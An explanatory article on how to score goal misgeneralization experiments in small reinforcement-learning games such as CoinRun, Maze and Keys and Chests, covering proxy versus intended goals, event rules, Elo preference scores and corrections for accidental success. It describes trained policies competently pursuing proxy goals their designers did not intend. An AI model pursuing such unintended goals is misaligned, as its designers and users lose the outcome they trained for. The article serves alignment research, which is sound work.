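# Scoring Goal Misgeneralization Experiments: Intended Goal, Proxy Goal or Neither

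## What a goal misgeneralization experiment has to distinguish

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system remains competent under conditions that differ from its training but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal a developer supplies is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. In goal misgeneralization, the system generalizes incorrectly from its training data, which can happen even when all the feedback in training was correct.

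Researchers study goal misgeneralization through experiments, often in small video games. They train a system where two goals call for nearly the same behaviour, then test it where the goals call for different behaviour. The intended goal is the one the designer wanted the system to learn, and the proxy goal is the other one. After each test run, someone has to decide whether the system followed the intended goal, the proxy goal or neither, and most of the difficulty lies in that decision.

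### Training on reward

Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system observes, such as the pixels of a game screen, to what it does, such as stepping left or jumping. In these experiments, the policy is usually a neural network. A level is one generated instance of the game, such as one maze layout. An episode is one run of a policy in one level, from the start until termination or a time limit.

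In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train a policy for 3 million steps to move through an 8-by-8 maze, one square at a time. The step onto the goal object gives +1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.1. Episodes end after 200 steps if the policy hasn't reached the object. A policy that reaches the object on its sixth step therefore gets 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and one that never reaches it gets −20. The network starts with random weights, so its first moves are close to random. The training algorithm runs many episodes, compares the reward that followed each action with a running prediction, and shifts the weights to make actions that did better than predicted more likely.

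The algorithm learns about the designer's intentions only through the reward. In a platform game where a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, the designer could give a reward of 1 for touching the coin or for first reaching the right of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, defines the proxy goal in the second way. If the two rewards agree in every training episode, the designer could swap one for the other, restart with the same random numbers, and get the same sequence of updates and the same final network. Training reward therefore cannot show which of the two goals the policy has learned, and more training of the same kind does not help.

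Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make this point more generally in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Training can produce either one, depending on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial weights. The role of chance is one reason to train with several seeds, the numbers that initialize each run's random number generator. Policies trained with different seeds may behave alike in training but differently at test.

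Goal misgeneralization can happen even if the two goals do not coincide perfectly in training. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, a policy gains reward for eating apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are almost always present in the short training episodes, so going for shields first is sensible. Training does contain the information that separates "shields while there are monsters" from "shields always", because the policy eats some apples and never gets a positive reward for a shield. But a policy with the second goal would still do well in training, which is enough to make the failure possible.

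### The four test environments

Four environments recur in this literature. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) adapted all four from Procgen, a suite of 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates the levels in every Procgen game, so a policy cannot succeed by memorizing a handful of them.

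| Environment | Layout in training | Layout at test | Intended goal | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin at a random accessible spot | Get the coin | Get to the right-hand end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-right corner |
| Maze II | A yellow diagonal line at a random spot | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem at random spots | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object |
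| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests | Collect keys |

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun before the suite existed, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), to measure how well policies cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach the coin. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. An episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives reward (10 points in Langosco and colleagues' version). Shah and colleagues use their own variant, in which they choose the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length and drop the coin until it lands on something solid.

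In both mazes, the policy moves a mouse up, down, left and right. Maze I tests whether the policy pursues an object or a location. In Maze II, the objects move around in both training and testing, so the choice is between shape and colour. The designer has to stipulate the intended goal in Maze II, because training on a yellow line fits both "collect lines" and "collect yellow objects". Langosco and colleagues therefore call pursuit of the yellow gem goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the policy to collect lines.

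Keys and Chests is a maze in which an agent collects keys in an inventory and uses up one key to open each chest. Only opening chests gives reward. Every key is worth fetching when there are three keys and six chests, but when there are six keys and three chests, half of the keys are useless and a detour to fetch them only delays opening the chests. Collecting keys, the proxy goal, is a means to opening chests, the intended goal, and the two goals never coincided exactly, even in training.

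### Wrong goal or lost ability

A policy that does badly at test may have kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, or it may no longer be acting competently. Langosco and colleagues call the first goal misgeneralization and the second a capability generalization failure. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy still acts capably under the new conditions but earns little of the training reward R because it seems to pursue a different reward R′. They formalize "capably" with a statistical comparison between goal-directed agents and fixed devices. In CoinRun, a capability generalization failure means that the policy dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

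Shah and colleagues also require that the system have the capabilities needed for the *intended* goal in the test setting; if it lacks them, they call the case a capability failure. Suppose a test level puts the coin on a ledge behind the starting point, where only a leftward jump can reach it, and no training level ever called for such a jump. The policy runs competently to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues' does so only if the policy could have made the jump. They propose to settle that by asking whether a little extra tuning would quickly produce the jump, though they describe this notion of capability as provisional. The stricter definition seems closer to what people worry about, but the experimenter can't tell from the failed episode alone whether the condition holds, and so needs a capability control,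 a separate test of whether the policy could have reached the goal it missed.

A fully formal version came in 2026 from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They treat an agent as a map that takes each possible version of the environment to a policy, and call it robustly capable if each of those policies is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected score. Let U be the training objective. The agent misgeneralizes on a new set of conditions if

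1. it is robustly capable with respect to U on all the training conditions, and
2. on the new conditions it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective Ũ, while its policies are very suboptimal for U: $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \ll \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for U.

They also prove that the danger is general. If training may output any robustly capable agent, and U and a sharply different Ũ have the same optimal policies under the training conditions, then training may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

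The definition is both too strict and too loose to use as a scoring rule. Trained networks are rarely optimal, so hardly any would strictly satisfy it, and it sets no numerical threshold for "≪". It is too loose because "some other" objective can be any objective. A policy that stands still against a wall is optimal for an objective that rewards standing there. Requiring Ũ to agree with U in training does not fix this, because an objective can reward getting the coin when it is at the right-hand end and standing still when it is elsewhere. Shah and colleagues guard against this by asking for a *non-trivial* task on which the system does nearly as well as possible. In practice, the experimenter writes down the candidate goals, ideally before looking at the test episodes, and considers only those.

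### Levels that separate the goals

An episode can bear on the choice between two goals only if the level makes them diverge. A distinguishing level is, in plain words, one in which pursuing the proxy goal well means doing badly on the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the formal version. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the reward that policy π can expect in level θ under the intended goal R, with later rewards counting slightly less, and $V^{\tilde R}$ for the same under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal:

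$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A test environment distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy goal by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible result on the intended goal.

In a maze with the cheese in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, and training in it gives no signal against a policy that goes optimally for the corner. If the cheese is instead away from the corner and 20 steps from the mouse, the best policy earns 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98, with the discount of 0.999 per step that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use. But a policy can be perfect on the proxy goal by walking to the corner and staying there, which earns 0. The level is therefore distinguishing by any margin below 0.98.

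The formal definition refers only to "some policy", so it is weaker than the plain-words version. In the second maze, a mouse that visits the corner and then goes to the cheese also scores perfectly on the proxy goal, and it loses only a little on the intended goal. The cheese's position alone is also an imperfect guide to whether a level distinguishes the two goals. If walls seal off the cheese, every policy scores zero on the intended goal, so the level can't distinguish them even when the cheese is far from the corner.

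### Why lost reward is not a score

The fall in reward between training and test cannot by itself distinguish goal misgeneralization from a breakdown in capability. Suppose two policies are tested on 100 distinguishing levels of Maze I. The first, a clear case of goal misgeneralization, takes the shortest route to the top-right corner and stays there. The second has broken down and pushes against the wall beside its starting square until time runs out. If the cheese is never on the first policy's route, neither policy collects any reward. Adding a penalty per step would not separate them either, since both would score −20 in every episode under Brown and Young's reward.

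Reward can be a misleading measure of competence, because a policy that skilfully pursues the wrong goal sometimes earns less than one that can't act competently at all. Shah and colleagues describe a 3D world in which a policy must visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to do so by following a partner that knows the order. When they replace the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the policy follows it skilfully and accumulates negative reward. When they instead turn the policy's view upside down, it gets stuck, and doing nothing in that world usually earns a reward of 0 or 1.

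So low test reward is necessary for goal misgeneralization but not sufficient to establish it. Before calling a low return goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measure how the policies perform in non-distinguishing levels and score the same policies on a proxy reward not used in training. In the maze, this proxy reward is 1 the first time the agent reaches the corner.

Once the experimenter scores both goals, each episode answers two yes-or-no questions, and there are four possible outcomes. In Maze I they look like this:

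- Intended only: the mouse reaches the cheese and never enters the corner.
- Proxy only: the mouse enters the corner and never reaches the cheese.
- Both: the mouse enters the corner and then reaches the cheese.
- Neither: the mouse reaches neither one before time runs out.

If reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the average test reward equals the share of "intended only" episodes plus the share of "both" episodes. It doesn't measure how the remaining episodes split between "proxy only" and "neither". An average of 0.2 over 100 episodes could come from a policy that went to the corner in the other 80 or from one that got stuck in all 80.

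The rules of the game can make some of the four outcomes impossible. Touching the coin ends a CoinRun episode, so a character that bumps into the coin on its way to the right-hand end counts as "intended only", whatever it was heading for. Brown and Young, who test policies in mazes with two objects, record which object the policy reaches first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps, which leaves three outcomes and excludes "both".

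"Neither" is the hardest of the four to interpret. It includes policies that died, got stuck or wandered, as well as policies that competently pursued a goal the experimenter had not thought to list. "Proxy only" is also ambiguous, but less so. Langosco and colleagues point out that a CoinRun policy that runs to the end of the level might be going right or towards a tall, left-facing wall, since both goals lead to the same spot in an ordinary level.

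## Choosing the events that count as reaching each goal

The same episode can be labelled "intended only" or "proxy only" depending on what the experimenter counts as reaching each goal, and several different rules can look reasonable. It's best to choose the rules before looking at any test episodes, because afterwards it is easy to drift towards the ones that give the most striking result.

### Marking the goals

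An event is a condition that a program can check at every step, such as "the mouse is on the cheese's square". Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose version of Maze I uses the top-left corner, count the proxy goal as reached when the mouse first steps onto the corner square. This event is unambiguous and rarely counts a mouse that is heading elsewhere. But a policy that goes to the corner and stops one square short counts as "neither". Widening the event to the nine squares nearest the corner fixes this, but it also credits the proxy goal to a mouse on its way to cheese two squares from the corner. A sensible choice is the corner square if the cheese always lay there in training, or the wider region if it could lie anywhere near the corner.

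An event can also fit several goals at once, as touching the end wall does in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues separated "go to the wall" from "go right" by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the policy reached the wall, it continued through to the right. If the runs had ended at the wall, all 114 cases would have fit both goals.

### First contact or final position

The simplest rule is to label each episode by whichever goal the policy reaches first. This gives exactly one label to every episode that reaches either goal, regardless of what happens later. But it can wrongly count an object that the policy only passes on its way to the other. In a maze with narrow corridors, for example, the only path to one object may run through the other. Langosco and colleagues report that their Maze II policy chose the object with the familiar colour over the one with the familiar shape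 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the mouse had to pass through one object to reach the other. A policy can also touch an object by accident when it could have avoided it, and those cases need a separate correction.

The alternative is to score the mouse's position when time runs out. This discounts objects that the mouse only passed, but it assumes that a policy stays at its goal after reaching it, which training gives it little reason to do. If touching the cheese ended every successful training episode, the policy was never trained on what to do next, so its behavior in an empty corner at test is weak evidence about what it was heading for. First contact therefore seems the better default, provided that the experimenter also records what happens afterwards.

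### Ending the episode

Abdel Sadek and colleagues end episodes differently in two mazes. In their corner maze, reaching the cheese ends the episode but reaching the corner doesn't. In a second maze, which contains cheese and a dish, touching either object ends the episode, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.

Ending the run when the agent reaches the proxy object treats the two objects alike, but it also makes the proxy object an obstacle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to treat the dish as a wall when they compute the best possible score for a level of the dish maze. If the dish sits in the only corridor to the cheese, no policy can get the cheese, and a mouse that tries to reach it will be counted as pursuing the dish.

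Letting the run continue after the mouse reaches the corner shows whether it then goes to the cheese. But under the corner maze's rule, the experimenter can't observe whether a mouse that reaches the cheese first would go on to the corner. A mouse that would have visited both therefore gets a label that depends on which was nearer.

The time limit also affects how episodes are scored. A short limit turns slow successes into "neither", while a long one gives a wandering policy more chances to reach a goal by accident. A long limit also gives a policy that has already reached the corner more time to find the cheese, which moves episodes from "proxy only" to "both". A reasonable minimum is the number of steps in the longest direct route that a level can contain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' limit of 128 steps meets this minimum, since no shortest path in their 13-by-13 grid is longer than that.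 In roughly 7% of the levels where they place the cheese at random, walls seal it off, so the policy can't reach it under any time limit.

If an episode can continue after the policy reaches the proxy, the experimenter needs a rule for runs that reach both goals. Suppose that 100 episodes in Maze I give 30 "intended only", 40 "proxy only", 20 "both" (always corner first) and 10 "neither". Going by first contact, the policy reached the proxy first in 60% of episodes. Crediting "both" to the intended goal, as average reward does, lowers the proxy's share to 40%. Both rules are defensible, because the mouse went to the corner first but also got the cheese, which a policy pursuing only the corner would not be expected to do. Keeping "both" as its own category avoids the decision, but readers will still want to assign those episodes to one goal or the other. Logging the step at which each event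 happens is safest, because anyone can then recompute the labels under another tie rule or a shorter limit.

### A worked case of three-way scoring

Brown and Young avoid ties by ending each run in their two-object mazes at the first object the policy reaches. They also discard mazes with sealed-off squares, so a policy that headed straight for an object would always reach one within their 200-step limit. A shortest route in an 8-by-8 maze has at most 63 steps, because it never visits a square twice.

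Each object has a colour and a shape. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible training goals. Brown and Young train 12 policies on one goal each, then train copies of these on a second goal to get 96 more. Policies trained alongside a distractor, an object that has no effect on reward, bring the total to 298. The tests add one new colour and two new shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each policy runs 100 episodes with each pair, for about 8.2 million episodes in all.

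If the policy reaches neither object, the episode counts as a choice of the "null object", a third option that stands for doing nothing.

Brown and Young want to know what each policy prefers, so they don't call either object the intended goal. A designer who trained a policy on a red diamond and tested it with a red ring and a blue diamond would have to say whether the intended goal was the colour or the shape. The policy trained only on a red diamond strongly prefers red objects and only weakly prefers diamonds, while the one trained only on a red cross prefers crosses to red objects. On average, shape matters more than colour. Preferences from a first training goal also tend to survive training on a second, so a test that offers only the latest goal and one alternative could miss what the policy prefers.

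**From counts to scores.** To summarize 276 results per policy, Brown and Young give each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the model puts the probability of choosing A over B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

This assumes the policy is Boltzmann-rational, meaning its choices are noisy but all based on a single set of scores. The odds then multiply, so a policy that picks crosses over rings at 3 to 1 and rings over pluses at 3 to 1 should pick crosses over pluses at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. No set of scores can fit a policy that prefers crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses.

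Brown and Young include the null object in the fit as another competitor. They turn each three-way result into three pairwise comparisons by leaving out one outcome at a time and rescaling the other two to sum to one. After fitting, they shift all of a policy's scores so that the null object scores 0. A positive score then means that the policy would reach that object more often than not if the only alternative were reaching nothing.

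Two invented policies show why this matters. Each score below comes from a single pair, whereas the real fit pools all the pairs.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cross | 60 | 6 |
| Reaches the ring | 20 | 2 |
| Reaches neither | 20 | 92 |
| Cross as a share of objects reached | 75% | 75% |
| Score of the cross | 191 | −474 |
| Score of the ring | 0 | −665 |

The gap between cross and ring is 191 points for both policies. Without the null object, they would look identical, even though policy B hardly ever reaches anything. This case is plausible, since Brown and Young's policies typically don't pursue most objects, and the average scores are negative.

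**How well the scores fit.** Brown and Young split each policy's 276 pairs into four parts and predicted each part from scores fitted to the other three. The scores correctly predicted which object the policy would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs (standard error 0.18 points), compared with 50% for guessing. This directional accuracy, as they call it, is good evidence that the choices are approximately consistent, although training did not require them to be. On average, the predicted share for an object differed from the observed share by about 9 percentage points.

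The 89.73% is easy to overinterpret because it excludes near-ties, pairs in which the two objects' rescaled shares differ by less than 10 percentage points. It also covers only the choice between the two objects, so policy B could score as well as policy A. It measures whether preferences are consistent and is little evidence of whether the policy is competent. Brown and Young trained each policy with only one seed, so we can't tell from this figure whether a second run of the same training would produce the same preferences.

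The treatment of null outcomes also affects a result in Brown and Young's appendices, for a method that predicts preferences from a policy's training history alone. Its directional accuracy is 87.71% when they keep the null outcome and 79.03% when they drop it and rescale. Rescaling can't change which object the method favours or which one the policy reached more often, so the difference presumably comes from the rule on near-ties. Policy B's 6 against 2 is a difference of 4 points out of 100 episodes, but 50 points without the 92 null episodes. Dropping the null outcome would then let in many pairs decided by a few episodes.

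### When a goal is not a place

No square in Keys and Chests corresponds to either goal. The mouse has to collect keys whichever goal it pursues, so the label has to be based on quantities rather than on whether the mouse reached a key.

The natural quantity is the return under each candidate goal, meaning the total reward that the episode would have earned if that goal had been the reward function. Let K be the number of keys the mouse collects and C the number of chests it opens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give 1 per chest for the intended goal, and they suggest a proxy goal that rewards both objects in a proportion set by a number η between 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the two returns are

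$$G_{\text{intended}} = C, \qquad G_{\text{proxy}} = (1-\eta)K + \eta C.$$

Their test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the level allows, or after 128 steps. Here are four invented episodes in one such level, with η = 0.1:

| What the mouse does | Keys | Chests | Intended return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches one key for each chest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
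| Collects every key, then opens the chests | 10 | 3 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Collects every key, opens one chest, runs out of time | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9.1 |
| Opens one chest, then gets stuck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Chest counts alone would group the first episode with the second and the third with the fourth, but key counts separate both pairs. Discounting helps only a little. If the first mouse opens its chests at steps 12, 25 and 40 and the second at steps 90, 100 and 110, a discount of 0.999 per step gives intended returns of 2.93 and 2.72. The second mouse's return is only about 7% lower, even though it collected seven useless keys.

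The second episode also resembles observed behavior. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper, describes a policy that goes out of its way to collect all the keys before it opens the last chest. If opening the last chest ends the episode, a key collector should do exactly this, because opening it early would forfeit the remaining keys.

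η needs to be fixed in advance because its value can reverse the ranking. At η = 0.9, the proxy goal mostly rewards opening chests, so the mouse that fetches one key per chest gets a proxy return of 3.0, while the mouse that collects ten keys and opens one chest gets 1.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the proxy goal hard to define here and instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying.

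A simpler option is to count surplus keys, those beyond the number of chests that the mouse can reach. In the level above, any key the mouse collects after the third is surplus. This method doesn't need η, but the mouse picks up every key it walks over, so collecting a surplus key on the direct route to a chest doesn't show which goal the mouse was pursuing. The mouse's route has to be checked to see whether it made a detour for the key.

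Counts can also miss pursuit of the proxy. Koch and colleagues' game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the policy occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those. Neither count rises during this behavior, so a rule based on counts would probably label the episode as a mouse that got stuck, though "trying to collect keys" describes it better.

### What an average return hides

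Researchers often average returns over many episodes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do over batches of 256 test levels. An average of 1.5 chests could mean that the mouse opened one or two chests in every episode, or that it opened all three in half of the episodes and none in the rest. The first pattern suggests a policy that is slow or easily distracted, while the second suggests a policy that does well in some layouts and fails in others.

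Reporting the average return under both goals helps but doesn't remove the problem. In 100 episodes of Maze I, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese under the intended goal and 1 for reaching the corner under the proxy goal, both averages would be 0.5 if the mouse reached only the cheese in 50 episodes and only the corner in the other 50. They would also be 0.5 if it reached both in 50 episodes and neither in the other 50. The share of "proxy only" episodes is 50% in the first case and zero in the second. In general, if the averages are a for the intended goal and p for the proxy goal, the share of episodes that reach both can lie anywhere between max(0, a + p − 1) and min(a, p), and the "proxy only" share is p minus that share. The averages determine the "proxy only" share only when at least one of them is 0 or 1.

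Averaging over seeds mixes outcomes in the same way. Four policies that always go to the cheese and four that always go to the corner produce the same averages as eight policies that each go to the cheese half the time. Event counts for each policy would distinguish the two cases.

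## Correcting for goals reached by accident

A CoinRun policy that reaches the coin by accident gets the same label as one that pursued it. This can happen easily because a policy that only moves right crosses much of the level. The accidental success rate is how often a policy that ignores a goal still reaches it.

In a maze, the layout of the corridors largely determines how often an agent reaches the cheese by accident. In an Alignment Forum analysis, Peli ran a Maze I policy in 10,000 random mazes and found that only 5,239 contained a decision square, where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the top-right corner. In the others, the cheese was on the way to the corner, so a mouse that always walked straight to the corner would reach the cheese in about 48% of the mazes.

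The rate also depends on where the experimenter puts the object. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues place the cheese within a region around the corner in some training levels, and vary the size of that region from the corner square alone to the whole maze. If a test placed the cheese only in the corner square, a corner-seeking mouse would get it every time. An accidental rate therefore applies only to a particular policy on a particular set of levels, so it's risky to reuse one from another study.

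### Estimating the accidental rate

One method is to make the object invisible to the policy. The coin stays in the game and touching it still ends the episode, but it no longer appears in the image the policy receives. This changes only the image, so the levels, the rules and the policy's skills stay the same, including how it jumps and how often it dies.

Another method is to remove the object, record the policy's path, and check whether the path crossed the spot where the object would have been. Until contact, the policy gets the same images as it would with an invisible object, so the two methods should agree for any one position. Removal takes fewer runs when there are many positions to check, because the experimenter can score one recorded path against all of them.

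Both methods assume that the policy behaves normally when it can't see the object. A mouse trained in mazes that always contained a goal might wander in an empty one, covering more squares than it would if it walked directly to a goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) avoids this by leaving a visible goal in the maze and hiding only a second object, which the mouse stepped on about 20% of the time.

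The third method is to write a simple policy by hand, such as "always go right", and count how often it gets the coin. The experimenter then knows that the policy ignores the coin. But the scripted and trained policies have only the levels in common. The scripted one may die more often, get stuck in different places or jump at different heights, and any of these can change how often it gets the coin.

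### Two baselines for CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues use an invisible coin to estimate how often a policy that ignores the coin would get it by accident. They describe their baseline as this rate, but they plot it on a graph of failures, so the plotted line is presumably the rate at which such a policy would miss the coin. Even when the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, the trained policy's rate of goal misgeneralization was lower than this baseline.

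A misgeneralization rate below the baseline may not mean that the policy sometimes went for the coin, because the two rates may treat deaths differently. Langosco and colleagues count an episode as goal misgeneralization only if the policy misses the coin *and* reaches the end of the level. Suppose a policy that ignores the coin touches it by accident in 55 of 100 episodes, dies before touching it in 10, and reaches the end without it in 35. Its miss rate is 45% and its misgeneralization rate is 35%. If the baseline counts deaths as misses, this policy would fall below it without ever seeking the coin.

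*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes policies trained with the coin at a random spot, instead of at the end, in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 used for training, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Even fewer levels gave the policy a reason to seek the coin, because a policy that ignored the coin would still have collected it by accident in many of the 2,000.

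Shah and colleagues ran the more direct comparison, testing the same trained policies with the coin visible and with it invisible. The rewards were nearly identical when averaged over 10 seeds, with 1,000 episodes each. This suggests that their policies got the coin almost entirely by accident. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm from Langosco and colleagues and added a memory component to their networks, so the two sets of policies may really have differed in how often they sought the coin.

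In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues use a scripted baseline instead. They trained a standard agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin at random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Their scripted policy, which switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, got the coin in 55.50%. With this many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

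They also tested two agents built with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), their proprietary method for working out which goal the designer meant. ACE collects images from 50 test levels, without reward information, and compares them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It then produces two candidate reward functions, which here corresponded to going right and getting the coin. The "prudent" agent maximizes the average of the two and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. For the other agent, a person looks at an image typical of each candidate and picks the correct one. This agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on test levels with the chosen candidate as its reward, and got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

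In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the standard agent's score is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' paper. They report that an author of that paper confirmed using a different baseline and considered the new scoring method reasonable. The baseline only partly explains the difference, since it can affect what people conclude from how often an agent touches the coin, but not how often the agent touches it.

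### Deriving a corrected rate

Suppose that a policy seeks the coin in a share q of episodes and ignores it in the rest. When it seeks the coin, it succeeds at rate u, the success rate of a competent coin-seeker. When it ignores the coin, it succeeds at the accidental rate b. The observed rate c is then

$$c = qu + (1-q)b,$$

and solving for q gives

$$q = \frac{c-b}{u-b}.$$

The table applies this to Armstrong and colleagues' three agents, with b = 55.50% and three possible values of u.

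| Agent | Observed coin rate | q if u = 100% | q if u = 90% | q if u = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.13% | 8.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% | 22.3% | 28.8% | 40.5% |
| ACE, human choice | 71.70% | 36.4% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

The correction makes a large difference. The standard agent missed the coin in 40.87% of levels, so counting every miss as goal misgeneralization would give a rate of about 41%. But if q is 8.2%, the agent ignored the coin in about 92% of levels and reached it by accident in more than half of those.

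With u = 100%, q is the number of extra coins the agent collected compared with the scripted policy, as a percentage of the coins the script missed. The script missed 44.50 coins per 100 levels, and the standard agent collected 3.63 more coins than the script, so q is 8.2%.

Shah and colleagues use a formula of the same form to measure how strongly a policy pursues trees in a tree-chopping game, but with returns instead of success rates. A random policy sets the bottom of the scale, and a policy that greedily goes for trees sets the top. They measure both ends, which is better than assuming that the top is 100%.

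Assuming that u = 100% is probably close to correct for CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues report that, with enough levels and training time, their algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for all CoinRun levels, though their coin was always on the far right. The assumption fails in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, where walls seal off the cheese in roughly 7% of levels, so u can't exceed about 93%. The best way to estimate u is to train a policy with the object at random positions and run it on the same test levels. If that isn't possible, setting u to 100% gives the lowest value of q consistent with c and b, provided c is above b.

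The formula also assumes that the policy is equally likely to seek the coin whether or not it would have hit the coin anyway. Suppose the coin is on the policy's usual path in 55 of 100 levels and off it in the other 45. The policy turns towards any coin it gets close to, which includes all 55 on the path and 5 of the others. It collects 60 coins, so q = 5/45, or 11%, even though it responded to the coin in 60% of levels. Here q measures how often the policy went for coins it would otherwise have missed. That is arguably the more useful quantity, but it isn't the share of episodes in which the policy was seeking the coin.

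This kind of policy is realistic. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. The policy was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the decision square. Using three distances in each maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the policy would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

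Finally, q can be negative. A policy that treats an oddly placed coin as an obstacle and jumps over it will touch a visible coin less often than an invisible one. It's better to report the negative value than to round it up to zero, because a negative q means that either the policy avoids the object or the baseline is wrong.

### When the baseline dies too often

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of b, and a scripted policy can give the wrong estimate even if it ignores the coin completely. To touch a coin by accident, a policy has to survive until it gets there. If r is the chance that the coin is on the policy's path and s is the chance that the policy survives long enough to reach it, the accidental rate is b = rs.

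Suppose that r is 74% for both of Armstrong and colleagues' policies, and that the scripted policy survives to the coin 75% of the time. Its accidental rate is then 55.5%, as observed. If the standard agent survives 80% of the time, it collects the coin in 59.2% of levels without seeking it. The five-point difference in survival would therefore explain the standard agent's whole advantage, and q should be zero instead of 8.2%.

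If the scripted policy dies more often than the trained one, b is too low and q is too high. The bias is worst for policies that seldom seek the coin. If we take 59.13% as the accidental rate, q falls to zero for the standard agent but only from 36.4% to 30.8% for the best ACE agent. So there is fairly robust evidence that the best ACE agent often seeks the coin, but only weak evidence that the standard agent ever does. The 30.8% would still be too high if the extra training on test levels also made the ACE agent better at surviving.

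A script that jumps at random could also make b too high, because it might touch coins on high platforms that a trained agent runs underneath. The simplest remedy is to run each trained agent on the same 50,000 levels with the coin invisible, which gives each agent a baseline that reflects its own skills.

Armstrong and colleagues looked at individual episodes. In one, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent goes back for the coin. This supports their interpretation, but the selected episodes are too few to determine whether q is 0% or 8%.

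### Forced contact in mazes

Langosco and colleagues generate their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one path between any two squares. A mouse heading for the yellow gem therefore sometimes has to step on the red line first.

Langosco and colleagues report a figure of 89% for the gem (n = 102) after excluding episodes where the line is on the way to the gem, but they don't mention excluding episodes where the gem is on the way to the line. If they kept these, each one counts towards the gem whichever object the mouse was heading for. This makes little difference when the preference is so strong. If 20 of the 102 episodes were of this kind, dropping them would leave about 71 of 82, or 87%. But for a policy with no preference, the same 20 episodes would raise the gem's share from 50% to 60%.

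A bigger problem is that the policy often couldn't see the line. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the policy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems about 20%. If the two happen independently, a mouse that goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would reach the gem first in 65% of episodes. That makes 65% a fairer comparison than 50%, though the 89% is still well above it.

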